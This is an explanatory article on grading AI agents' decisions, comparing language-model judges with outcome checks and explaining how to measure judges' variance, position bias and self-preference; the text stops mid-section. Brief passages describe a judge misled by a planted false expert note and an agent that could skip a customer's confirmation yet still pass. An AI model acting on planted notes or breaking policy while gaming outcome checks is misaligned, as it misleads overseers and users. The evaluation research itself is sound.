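# Grading AI decisions: why language-model judges vary, and how outcome-based evaluation replaces them

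## What it means to grade a decision

A decision-making evaluation scores what an artificial intelligence (AI) system chooses to do under uncertainty. In most familiar AI tests, the testers instead write questions whose answers they already know, in medicine or mathematics for example, and count how many the system gets right. That suits a system that only answers questions. But developers now also turn large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, into agents that call software tools, change records and spend money over many steps. An agent's choices need scoring too, and the scorer is very often a second language model.

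Some decisions, such as how to handle a refund request, come close to having a known answer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer-service conversations in which one language model plays the customer and another, the agent under test, works for the shop. In one of them, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy permits only one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she wants whichever option saves her more, and she wants to hear both figures. The agent has to learn this from her, look up the order, work out that the return saves more ($54.04 against $41.64) and submit it. The agent has only partial information throughout, but the task was designed to have one correct final result.

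Nobody can write down the correct result of a trade beforehand, because it depends on what prices do next. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on finding and computing financial facts, and on trading on historical cryptocurrency prices. Skill at one did not carry over to the other. Google's Gemma3-27B, a fairly small model, came last at retrieving facts, with 9.3 points out of 100, and first at trading, with 51.7. Extended reasoning added 26 points to Qwen3-32B's retrieval score and almost nothing to its trading score. There were only six trading tasks, so luck may explain some of Gemma's lead.

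A choice between two research plans is harder still to score, because the results may take months to arrive and nobody sees what the rejected plan would have produced. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) instead asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals and treated their preferences as the right answers. The researchers' first ratings agreed only an estimated 53% of the time. Estimated agreement reached 77% after the researchers had discussed their disagreements and Baig and colleagues had kept only confident ratings and clear gaps between proposals.

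Business strategy has all of these difficulties at once. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) describe strategic decisions as complex, high-stakes and partly irreversible, with no clear precedents and late, noisy feedback. They ran 34 models through a business-school simulation in which the player divides a battery maker's research budget between an established technology and an emerging one over eight periods. Models from early 2025 beat the average of past MBA students. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, newer models that did better on other benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), fell below it. They put too much into the existing business. This result depends on Allen and McDonald's score, which counts revenue from the new technology alongside total profit and total revenue. The newer models did well on profit alone.

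### Decision quality and outcome

Suppose an agent can pay 100 dollars for a 40% chance of receiving 300. The average payout is 0.4 × 300 = 120 dollars, so the bet has an expected gain of 20 dollars. An agent that can afford the loss and will face many similar bets should take it, even though it will lose its 100 dollars 60% of the time.

Decision quality is how good a choice was given what the agent could have known when it made it. The outcome is what happened afterwards. Suppose an agent can buy a ticket with a 40% chance of leaving it 200 dollars up and a 60% chance of leaving it 100 dollars down. Buying is the sound choice because it gains 20 dollars on average, but anyone who grades the agent on a single result will mark that choice down six times out of ten. Comparing agents does not help, because an agent that refuses the ticket has made the poorer choice yet finishes ahead 60% of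 the time. The size of a single result is not much more informative. Its standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is about 147 dollars, roughly seven times the average gain that the grader is trying to detect.

The decision theorist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that a decision is "a bet", so a grader should look at the stakes and the odds. Decision analysts regard this as elementary, but people find it hard to follow. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 40 people to rate, on a scale from −30 to 30, the thinking of a man who passed up a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. The participants knew the odds and knew that the man had no further information. On average, they rated the same decision 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he won nothing.

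In another of their experiments, on medical decisions, Baron and Hershey questioned eight participants afterwards. Seven said that outcomes should not count, but all seven had let outcomes sway them. Eight people is a very small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated a medical case with 692 participants and found the same effect, including among those who said that the outcome should not matter.

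Results can still be evidence of how good a decision was. Baron and Hershey distinguish what only the decision maker knew from what the grader also knows. The result adds nothing if the grader already knows all the odds, as with the 100-dollar ticket, but if the decision maker may have known more than the grader, a good result hints that it did. A grader can also learn about the odds from the results of many similar decisions. Someone grading a trading agent is usually in this position. Nobody knows the true odds of a price rise, and an agent's written reasons may not be the ones that drove its trades, so results over many episodes (each a complete run of an agent on one task) may be the best evidence available.

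### The two kinds of grader

An LLM judge is a language model with instructions to grade another model's output or actions. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the process as a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the item being evaluated, C is the accompanying context, such as instructions or a reference answer, and ŷ is the verdict. For an agent, x is usually the transcript, the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results. The judge's only other information is what it learned in training.

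A judge can score each output on its own, which is called pointwise grading, or pick the better of two, which is called pairwise grading. Pairwise grading picks up small differences that separate scores can miss, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten agents to 4,950 for a hundred. Either format can use a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. A judge can also return a pass or fail on each criterion in a rubric.

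*LiveMACE* (2026), an evaluation of trading agents, gives each judge information about the account and the agent's whole decision trace. The judge returns four scores from 0 to 10 with a reason of at most 60 words. The scores cover whether the agent chose relevant tools, called them efficiently, consulted the main data sources, and stayed faithful in its reasoning to what the tools returned. The prompt instructs the judge to give scores even when the evidence is weak, but to keep them conservative. None of the four scores measures whether the trade was a good bet or whether it made money.

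Outcome-based grading replaces a judge's reading with a fixed rule that a program applies to what happened. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide Anthropic published in January 2026, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by telling the customer it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

For Mei Davis's return, the rule in τ-bench multiplies two checks, each worth 0 or 1:

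r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the shop's final database matches the correct one exactly. The second is 1 if the agent's messages to the customer contain "54.04" and "41.64". The agent passes only if both factors are 1, regardless of how the conversation went. Yuan and colleagues grade trades by combining total return (35%) with the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk (30%), the share of winning trades (20%) and a penalty for the largest fall in the account's value (15%).

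Even research choices can sometimes be scored by their outcomes. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) has the model under test propose machine-learning experiments, which a second, fixed model codes and runs. It compares how much computing time the tested model and a human expert need to reach the same result. If the expert takes 20 hours on a graphics processor and the model takes 10, the model scores 2. This works because Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick, checkable results, which many research plans lack.

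Each kind of grader misses something that the other can catch. A judge that reads only the transcript cannot check files, database records or live web pages, as You and colleagues point out, so a run can look complete to the judge and still be wrong. An outcome check can miss a broken rule that doesn't affect the final result. As Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent could break the shop's policy by submitting Mei Davis's return without first getting her explicit confirmation. The agent would still pass because the final database would be exactly the same, though a judge reading the conversation could notice the missing confirmation.

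One response is to give the judge tools so that it can query the database before it decides. This supplies missing evidence but does not guarantee that the judge will use it well. In one case from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges with tools checked a database migration, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One of them had also received a false note, supposedly from an expert screener, and it still graded the run as a failure.

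Another response is to use both graders. In Anthropic's sample evaluation of a refund, a program checks that the system has processed the refund and closed the ticket, and an LLM judge decides whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, moved in this direction in March 2026. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), 112 of the benchmark's 114 retail tasks are now set to combine the database check with statements for an LLM to judge, but only 40 of them contain any such statements.

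### How LLM judges spread

Before LLM judges, a developer who wanted to score free-form text could pay people to read it, which was slow and expensive, or use a formula that measured its overlap with a reference text. The formulas were cheap, but an excellent answer could score poorly if it shared few words with the reference.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) established the alternative of using a language model as the judge. MT-Bench is a set of 80 open-ended questions with follow-ups, on subjects from travel writing to algebra. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. GPT-4, then the strongest judge available, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. It could also grade more replies than any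 team of human raters, and it wrote out a reason for each verdict.

Others adopted the method quickly. By May 2026, *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) described it as a standard alternative to human evaluation. The paper also warned that most LLM judges look at single outputs and are poorly suited to the many steps of an agent's run. The 2023 result is also hard to apply to decisions. Agreement with people was the right test for Zheng and colleagues because they wanted to know which reply people would prefer, but whether a trade was a good bet does not depend on how many readers like the reasoning behind it.

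### Bias, variance, reliability and validity

Suppose a judge grades the same transcript three times and returns 6, then 8, then 7. That spread is variance. It is run-to-run variance when the same judge produces it under the same settings, and between-judge variance when the grade changes because a different model does the judging. Bias is error in a consistent direction. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) gives the examples of judges that favour whichever answer comes first, or the longer one regardless of quality. A simple way to put the two together is:

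grade = quality + bias + noise

Averaging repeated grades reduces the noise but not the bias. If a judge adds a point for length, the average of a thousand of its grades will still be a point too high.

A measure is reliable if it gives the same result again, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A grader can be reliable without being valid. Zheng and colleagues tried to stop GPT-4 from changing its verdict when they swapped the order of two answers. Adding worked examples to the prompt made its verdicts more consistent, but they cautioned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy" and left the examples out of their main experiments. Outcome checks can also be reliable without being valid. The database comparison in τ-bench gives the same result each time it is run on the same episode, so it will consistently pass the agent that skipped the customer's confirmation.

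Besides noise from the grader, results contain noise from the world, which a fixed grading rule does not reduce. GPT-4o, a leading model when τ-bench appeared in 2024, completed about 61% of the benchmark's retail tasks on a single attempt, but its average chance of completing the same task on all eight attempts was only about 25%. The grading rule and starting database were the same each time, but the simulated customer's wording and the agent's replies varied, so some of this spread reflects the agent choosing better on some runs than on others. In a market, price movements that no agent could have foreseen add further noise.

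The two kinds of noise need different remedies. Grading one transcript repeatedly shows how much the grader's scores vary, but it takes new episodes to show how much the agent's results vary. When Yuan and colleagues had three LLM judges mark the same responses, the judges disagreed widely about the fact-finding tasks and hardly at all about the trading, where a formula did the scoring. The formula removed the judges' noise from the trading score, but it didn't show whether the same agent would have done as well on another month's prices.

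## How much a judge's grades vary, and how to measure it

To find out how much a judge's grades vary, a developer first has to save a set of outputs and leave them alone, so that a changed grade cannot come from a new run by the agent. With the outputs fixed, the developer changes one part of the grading at a time:

1. Repeat the identical call to the same judge.
2. In pairwise grading, swap the order of the two answers.
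3. Reword the instructions without changing what they ask for.
4. Change the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words.
5. Give the same outputs to a different judge model.

The other steps need the first as a baseline. If a verdict changes after a rewording, the wording may be the cause, but the verdict might also have changed if the original call had been repeated unchanged.

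### Repeating the call

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, carried out most of this audit on 29 questions from ten categories, including coding, ethics and reasoning. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each answered every question. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged the answers. Each judge compared every pair 50 times and also scored each answer on its own 50 times, from 1 to 10.

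The flip rate is the share of repeats that go against the judge's own most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − max(n_A, n_B, n_tie) / N

Here N is the number of repeats, and n_A, n_B and n_tie are the numbers of verdicts for answer A, answer B and a tie. If a judge picks A in 40 of 50 repeats, its flip rate is 20%. Two single calls disagree more often than that, because either one can return the less common verdict. With only two possible verdicts, the chance that they disagree is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%.

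The mean flip rate across both judges was 13.6%, but the rate varied widely between questions. Each judge had a flip rate above 20% on eight of the 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini reached 56% on a reasoning question; a rate above 50% is possible because the judge had three verdicts to choose from. In the paper's question-by-question list, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict on 11 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini never did on 14.

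Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality. When the judges scored them separately, the two sets averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The 13.6% flip rate therefore applies to hard comparisons, and a judge choosing between a sound trade and a reckless one should flip less often.

For numerical scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. There are several versions. Yagubyan used the one that statisticians write as ICC(2,1):

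ICC = σ²_items / (σ²_items + σ²_runs + σ²_residual)

The first variance is the spread between the answers' underlying scores. The second comes from some runs scoring lower overall than others, and the third is everything left over. A judge that always repeated its scores exactly would have an ICC of 1. GPT-4o-mini's was 0.58 and GPT-4.1-mini's was 0.77, so rerunning the judge accounted for 42% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's scores and 23% in GPT-4.1-mini's.

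An ICC depends on the items graded as well as on the judge. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, which looks large here because nearly all the answers were excellent. If the answers' underlying scores had varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would have given an ICC of 4 / (4 + 0.36) = 0.92. Reporting the noise in points alongside the ICC is safer.

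Other judges are no steadier when they score single answers. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025), 12 judge models rated each answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The steadiest models gave their most common score for an answer only 70 to 80% of the time, and the least steady did so 40 to 50% of the time.

Girrbach and colleagues also tested a way to avoid the repeats. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score, and a program can average the scores weighted by those probabilities. If a judge gives 50% to a score of 7, 40% to 8 and 10% to 9, the weighted score is 3.5 + 3.2 + 0.9 = 7.6. This removes the randomness of drawing one number. The method works only if the model's provider reveals the probabilities and the judge gives its score without writing out its reasoning first.

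### Order, wording and temperature

Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers across the 50 repeats, so the flip rates above combine the effects that the first two steps of the audit measure. A judge that always chose the first answer would have had a flip rate near 50%, even though its verdict for either order would never change. An audit can separate the two effects by running, for example, 25 repeats in each order and comparing the majority verdicts. A preference for one position is a systematic error, so more votes in the same order will not remove it.

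In the third step, Yagubyan took ten of the questions and wrote a second prompt that asked for the same decision in different words. Each judge voted 20 times under each prompt. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question, or 25%. The new wording may not have caused all of these changes, because the second prompt also told the judge to think step by step, and a majority of 20 votes on a near-tie can change even when the prompt stays the same.

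A developer who only repeats one prompt will miss the variation caused by its wording. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeats measure the randomness in the judge's word choices, whereas an evaluation in use normally sticks to one phrasing and keeps whatever error that phrasing introduces. The paper recommends paraphrasing the scoring instruction while holding the responses and the checklist fixed, and warns that three paraphrases are too few. If the effects of wording follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for their variance, estimated from three wordings, runs from about a quarter of the estimate to almost 40 times the estimate.

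The developer's next step depends on the kind of instability. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) separates sensitivity to the prompt from general measurement error, and recommends checking both before comparing a judge's grades with people's. If measurement error is low but scores shift between prompts, the prompt is the main problem. If the scores are mostly measurement error, the model itself is probably unsuitable as a judge.

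Temperature works differently. When a judge gives its verdict directly, the chance of verdict i at temperature T is:

p(i) = exp(a_i / T) / Σ_j exp(a_j / T)

where a_i is the raw score that the model assigns to that verdict. Suppose A's raw score is 1 higher than B's, and those are the only options. At a temperature of 1 the judge picks A 73% of the time. At 0.5 it picks A 88% of the time, and at 0.1 practically always. The favourite never changes. Lowering the temperature only makes the judge repeat its favourite more often, however slight the preference behind it, so a near-tie can look like a settled opinion.

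Experiments fit this account fairly well. *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Sleem and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 500 questions at six temperatures, ten times each. When Qwen3-Next-80B compared pairs of answers without written reasoning, 98% of consecutive repeats matched at a temperature of 0.01 and 84% at 3.0. Its agreement with human labels fell only from 61% to 59%. Judges that wrote out their reasoning first were generally less consistent, since each sampled word can change the rest of the argument. At high temperatures, judges also stopped following the required output format, and in the worst case a program could not read 49% of the verdicts.

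Setting the temperature to 0 often fails to remove all the randomness from a judge's grades, though in principle it should. In Yagubyan's test it cut GPT-4o-mini's mean flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 13.9% to 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small rounding differences in how the provider's computers process requests, though answer order could explain some of them. Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, had five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic score a company chatbot's answers ten times at temperatures of 0 and 1. At 0, Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated its scores almost exactly, but the two Claude models varied nearly as much as at 1, and Claude Haiku 4.5's scores for completeness varied slightly more. Because the effect differs between models, a developer should audit the judge at the temperature the evaluation will use.

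### Changing the judge

Two judges can agree often simply because both usually give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The observed agreement is p_o, and p_e is the agreement expected if each judge kept its own mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In Yagubyan's comparison of two judges, GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict was answer A on 21 of the 29 questions and answer B on 8. GPT-4.1-mini's was A on 17, B on 9 and a tie on 3. The two judges agreed on 22 questions, so p_o is 0.76. Chance agreement is (21 × 17 + 8 × 9 + 0 × 3) / 29² = 0.51. Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.51, which statisticians usually call moderate. Each verdict is the majority of 50 votes, which removes most of the run-to-run noise, so the remaining disagreement comes mainly from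 using a different model.

*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for German public administration, compared the variation in one judge's repeated grades to the variation between judges. GPT-4o Mini graded 200 outputs per task ten times each, and then three judges from different companies each graded a set of 200. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was about 0.05 for one judge's repeated grades of the same output and 0.10 to 0.22 between judges, or two to four times as large.

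The judges disagreed partly because they applied different standards. When they graded whether an answer stuck to its source, GPT-4o Mini gave the lowest score to 90% of the outputs because it required the source to state each causal link explicitly, while Llama 3.3 70B accepted reasonable inferences. Repeating the grading will not resolve a difference like that. Adjusting for each judge's overall strictness would not have resolved it either, because the judges agreed no better on the order of the outputs than on their exact scores.

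The effect of a prompt's wording also depends on the judge. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, collected more than a million scores from four judges, using nine kinds of prompt in 27 languages. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variation in scores, the choice of prompt explained 1.2%, and particular combinations of the two explained a further 5.6%. For example, writing the instructions in the same language as the text raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Most of the texts were human-written reference answers that scored near the top of the scale, so the percentages might be quite different for agent transcripts. But a prompt that steadies one judge may not steady another, so an audit should try each wording with each judge.

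### Why it takes eleven votes

When a judge's verdicts vary, the obvious remedy is to ask it several times and take the majority. To see how many votes this needs, Yagubyan drew random samples from the 50 verdicts on each question and checked how often the sample's majority matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched 86.6% of the time. With three votes, the majority matched about 90% of the time, and it took 11 votes to reach 95%.

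Eleven votes is more than the average flip rate would suggest. If every question had a flip rate of 14%, a majority vote of three would match 94.7% of the time (0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14) and a majority vote of five would match 97.8% of the time, so about five votes should be enough.

Adding up the flip rates of the individual questions, however, shows that the eight least stable questions for each judge produced about 77% of all its flips. One vote is nearly always enough on the stable questions, but extra votes help very slowly on the unstable ones. GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 44% on two questions. At that rate, 11 votes give the true majority only 66% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 185 votes. For the 15 questions with average flip rates of 10% or more, Yagubyan found that even 50 votes fell short of 95%.

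Collecting 185 votes is probably not worthwhile. A flip rate of 44% already shows that the judge has almost no preference between the two answers, so it is more sensible to record a tie. A majority vote also reflects only the judge's own usual verdict. Eleven votes recover the majority verdict GPT-4o-mini would give over 50 runs, which may differ from another judge's verdict or be wrong.

### More repeats or more judges

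An example with invented numbers shows how much each remedy can reduce the variance. Suppose a judge grades one transcript on a ten-point scale, and the error in its grade has three independent parts. The choice of judge contributes a variance of 0.6, the wording of the prompt contributes 0.3, and the individual run contributes 0.5.

| What the developer averages | Calls | Variance of the average |
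|---|---|---|
| One judge, one wording, one run | 1 | 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.4 |
| One judge, one wording, ten runs | 10 | 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.5/10 = 0.95 |
| Three judges, each with its own wording, one run each | 3 | 1.4/3 = 0.47 |

Ten calls to the same judge reduce the error less than three calls to different judges. Repeated calls reduce only the last part of the error, so even a thousand of them would leave a variance of 0.9. The invented figure for the judge is realistic. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models judge one another's answers to the questions in MT-Bench, also on a ten-point scale. The variance between judges ranged from 0.34 to 0.95, depending on which model's answers they were grading.

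The 0.47 relies on some generous assumptions. Each judge needs a separately written prompt. If all three share one wording and it shifts their grades equally, the variance is 0.6/3 + 0.3 + 0.5/3 = 0.67. The judges' errors also have to be independent, which is unlikely for models that learned from much the same text. When k grades have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the variance of their average is:

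σ²/k × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, three judges give a variance of 0.93, hardly better than ten calls to one judge. Adding more judges would never bring it below 0.7.

These variances do not measure any bias that all the judges share. Zhu and colleagues note the same limitation of their own method, which uses the panel's average as its standard.

Having the judges take turns still improves on using a single judge, and it needs no more calls. The first judge grades one answer, the second grades the next, and so on round the panel. Each judge's average strictness cancels out because every judge appears equally often. Zhu and colleagues tested this with five calls per question. When one judge did all the grading, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice in 51% of resampled trials. Picking a judge at random for each call reduced this to 33%, and taking turns reduced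 it to 20%.

To estimate the variances for a real evaluation, a developer must have every judge grade the same outputs several times under every wording. Five judges, five wordings and five repeats require 125 calls per output. This is expensive, but a modest sample of outputs is enough to show which part of the error is largest.

### Spending calls where grades vary most

If run-to-run noise turns out to matter, some outputs need more repeats than others. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, worked out how to divide a fixed number of calls among many outputs so that the largest error in any output's average grade is as small as possible. Their rule sends the next call to the output with the highest value of:

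σ_i² / n_i

Here σ_i² is the variance of the judge's grades for output i, and n_i is the number of times the judge has graded it so far. The ratio is the squared standard error of the output's average grade, so each new call goes to the output whose average is least certain. In the long run, each output's share of the calls is proportional to its variance.

If one output's grades have a variance of 4, another's have a variance of 1, and the budget is 100 judge calls, an equal split leaves squared errors of 4/50 = 0.08 and 1/50 = 0.02. Splitting the calls in proportion to variance gives the first output 80 calls and the second 20, and both errors become 0.05.

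The variances aren't known in advance, so the practical version of the method, which Saha and colleagues call ROBIN-HOOD, starts by grading every output the same number of times. It then estimates each variance, deliberately on the high side, to avoid giving too few grades to an output whose first grades happened to be similar.

They tested this on 1,000 chatbot answers, with Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano each grading four qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. They claim the method needs about half as many calls as an equal split, which is fair, though not guaranteed. With 50,000 calls, the method's worst error was smaller than an equal split's with 100,000 in four of the eight combinations of judge and quality, and somewhat larger in the other four.

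The method needs many calls. Its opening phase alone took about 20 per answer, so a team limited to five per transcript would never finish that phase. The method also assumes that the judge has no bias. If a developer applied the same rule to pairwise votes, most of the calls would go to near-ties, where it matters least which answer wins. Yagubyan suggests a simpler way to achieve the same aim, by collecting 5 to 10 votes on everything and then 20 to 50 on the borderline cases.

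### When averaging rescues a ranking

Variation in single grades may matter little to someone who only wants to know which agent is better. The best evidence comes from Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*. Their test, Proactivity-Gym, has an AI assistant work for a simulated user over seven to ten simulated days and scores what the assistant does without being asked. They ran each of 23 combinations of model and agent software 90 times. Two recent models, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8-Flash, graded all 2,070 runs.

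Among other things, the judges graded a decision in each scenario where two tasks compete for the user's time, and the assistant has to deal with the urgent one and explicitly put off the other. The judges gave the same verdict on 89.7% of runs, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.438. Passes were rare (Qwen passed 12.5% of the runs and Gemini 7.9%), so two judges passing runs at random at those rates would have agreed about 82% of the time.

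Yet when Oh and colleagues averaged the scores for each combination of model and software, the two judges' results correlated at 0.950 for these decisions, 0.980 for the user's likely trust in the assistant, and 0.993 for the quality of its work. Averaging over 90 runs shrinks independent errors to about a tenth of their original size, so two judges that often disagree about single runs still produce nearly the same ranking.

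The agents in this test were easy to tell apart, though, because their pass rates on the decisions ranged from 0 to 62%. A high correlation over such a wide range does not show that the judges would agree about two agents a few points apart. The 0.993 also overstates the judges' agreement, because the score for quality of work includes rule-based checks that give the same result whichever model is judging. The 0.950 is the better guide because it depends only on the judges' verdicts.

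The judges' absolute scores still differed after averaging. Qwen graded the assistant as having given the urgent task priority in 31% of runs, and Gemini did so in 57%. A company that required a pass rate of at least 50% before release could reach opposite decisions depending on which judge it used. Judges that agree may also share a mistake. Both graded assistants fairly leniently when they took more or less initiative than the user wanted, but the 30 people in a separate part of the study lost trust sharply after a single such lapse.

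If one judge is a point stricter than another with every agent, both rank the agents in the same order. The order can change when a judge is stricter with some agents than with others. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own answers an average of 8.02, the same average it gave Gemini 3 Flash's answers. GPT-5.2 gave the same two models 6.09 and 8.20. Switching the judge from Qwen to GPT-5.2 lowered Qwen's average by almost two points and raised Gemini's by about 0.2. Having Qwen grade more questions would only have confirmed the tie between the two models.

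A single judge could therefore get the winner wrong in half of the trials, even with 80 questions and five answers to each. The mistake was often small, because the panel's average scores for the top two models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, differed by only about 0.03 points. An evaluation with errors this large cannot separate models that close. Dalerci and colleagues recommend reporting tiers instead of exact ranks in such cases. On their question-answering tasks, 15 of the 39 models were statistically indistinguishable from the leader.

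A developer who already has grades from several judges can use them to check whether the choice of judge affects which agent wins, by ranking the agents separately under each judge. If the top agent differs between judges, collecting more grades from any one judge won't show which judge is right, so the developer needs other evidence.

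## Whether a consistent judge is right about decisions

To check whether a judge is right, a developer needs decisions that somebody has labeled for quality without the judge's help. The developer has the judge grade the same decisions without seeing the labels, then counts how often the grades match them. The check can only be as reliable as the labels, and a label based on a mathematical proof or a passing software test is stronger than one based on an expert's opinion.

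In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges that compared pairs of answers from three benchmarks. MT-Bench records which answer human experts preferred. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, on subjects such as mathematics and coding, labeled for objective correctness. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected answer.

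Among the best judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 96.4% of JudgeBench's objective labels and Claude Opus 4.6 matched 95.6%, even though Norman and colleagues had switched off or tightly limited most models' step-by-step reasoning. On MT-Bench, no judge matched more than 85.1% of the labels, and the weaker judges were close behind. GPT-4o, for example, matched 83.2% there but only 66.7% on JudgeBench.

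A judge's rank on one benchmark was a poor predictor of its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. Some of these changes mean little, because the judges' MT-Bench scores were so close that a small difference could change a rank. But a developer who wants to know whether an agent's choices were correct should not pick a judge based on how well it agrees with people's preferences.

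### Checking the chance correction

Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement flatters judges, because some of it would happen by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of the MT-Bench labels, but its kappa was only 0.511. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three possible labels (A, B and tie). The arithmetic does not support this:

(0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77

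If both figures covered the same items, chance agreement would have to be about 69% to bring kappa down to 0.511. More likely, they cover different items. The 84.9% excludes every pair that people called a tie. The paper doesn't state outright whether kappa also excludes ties, but if it includes them, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to matching about 67% of all the labels. A judge that picks winners well but rarely recognises ties would be likely to produce both figures.

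RewardBench offers a check because every pair has a winner. Gemini matched 95.6% of the benchmark's labels. If the two labels were equally common, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be about 0.91, slightly above the reported 0.898.

Chance correction is still worthwhile, but a developer should calculate raw agreement and kappa on the same items and report ties separately. Ties matter more for decisions than for exam questions because two options can be equally good. When they are, a judge that always picks a winner will rank one agent above another for no reason.

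### Order, length and model family

Agreement with labels shows how often a judge is wrong, but not why. A developer can test for particular biases by changing something that should not affect the verdict and checking whether the verdict changes.

The first thing to change is the order of the answers. Norman and colleagues showed each pair both ways round and defined position bias as:

position bias = |P(first answer wins) − 0.5|

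On position bias, an even-handed judge scores 0, and one that always picks the first answer scores 0.5. A second measure, test-retest reliability, is the judge's agreement with itself over three to five runs, corrected for chance. Qwen 3 8B had both the highest reliability, at 0.992, and the highest position bias, at 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. Both judges gave almost the same verdicts on every run, but those verdicts partly reflected a preference for one position.

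The size of the bias is uncertain. A judge that picked the first answer 69% of the time would have to change its verdict on at least 38% of pairs when the order was reversed, but the paper reports that Qwen did so on only 19% of MT-Bench pairs. Even 19% is a lot for a judge that almost always gives the same verdict when the order stays the same.

Harder questions made most judges more sensitive to order. On JudgeBench, Qwen's share of changed verdicts rose to 37%, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 13% to 38%. The share for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from about 4% to 2%. A developer should test the effect of swapping the order on the decisions the judge will grade, because an easy test set can make an order-sensitive judge look consistent.

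The usual remedy for position bias is to run every comparison in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of calls. It prevents the bias from deciding the winner, but verdicts that agree in both orders can still be wrong.

Bias toward longer answers used to be a serious worry, but Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of it. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. The researchers used only one set of instructions, though, and warn against concluding that the problem has gone away. A simple correlation also can't separate any bias toward length from real differences in quality. A more direct test would be to pad the written reasons in one agent's transcript with sentences that add nothing and see whether the grade goes up.

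Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output, or that of closely related models. Norman and colleagues did not test for it. Someone with grades from several judges can estimate it by measuring how much more generous a judge is, relative to another judge, to its own answers than to a third model's. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B graded its own answers 1.93 points higher than GPT-5.2 did, but graded Gemini 3 Flash's answers 0.18 points lower. General leniency would have raised Qwen's grades for both models. The gap of 2.11 points therefore suggests that Qwen favoured itself, although GPT-5.2 may also have been unusually hard on Qwen. Objective labels would settle this by showing whether the judge's mistakes tend to favour its own family.

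### Whether the verdict follows the rubric

A rubric is supposed to control what a judge rewards. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested whether it does. They had four judges compare answers to difficult chatbot questions. Each judge scored five criteria (correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style) and then gave an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues then tried to predict the verdict from the judge's own scores:

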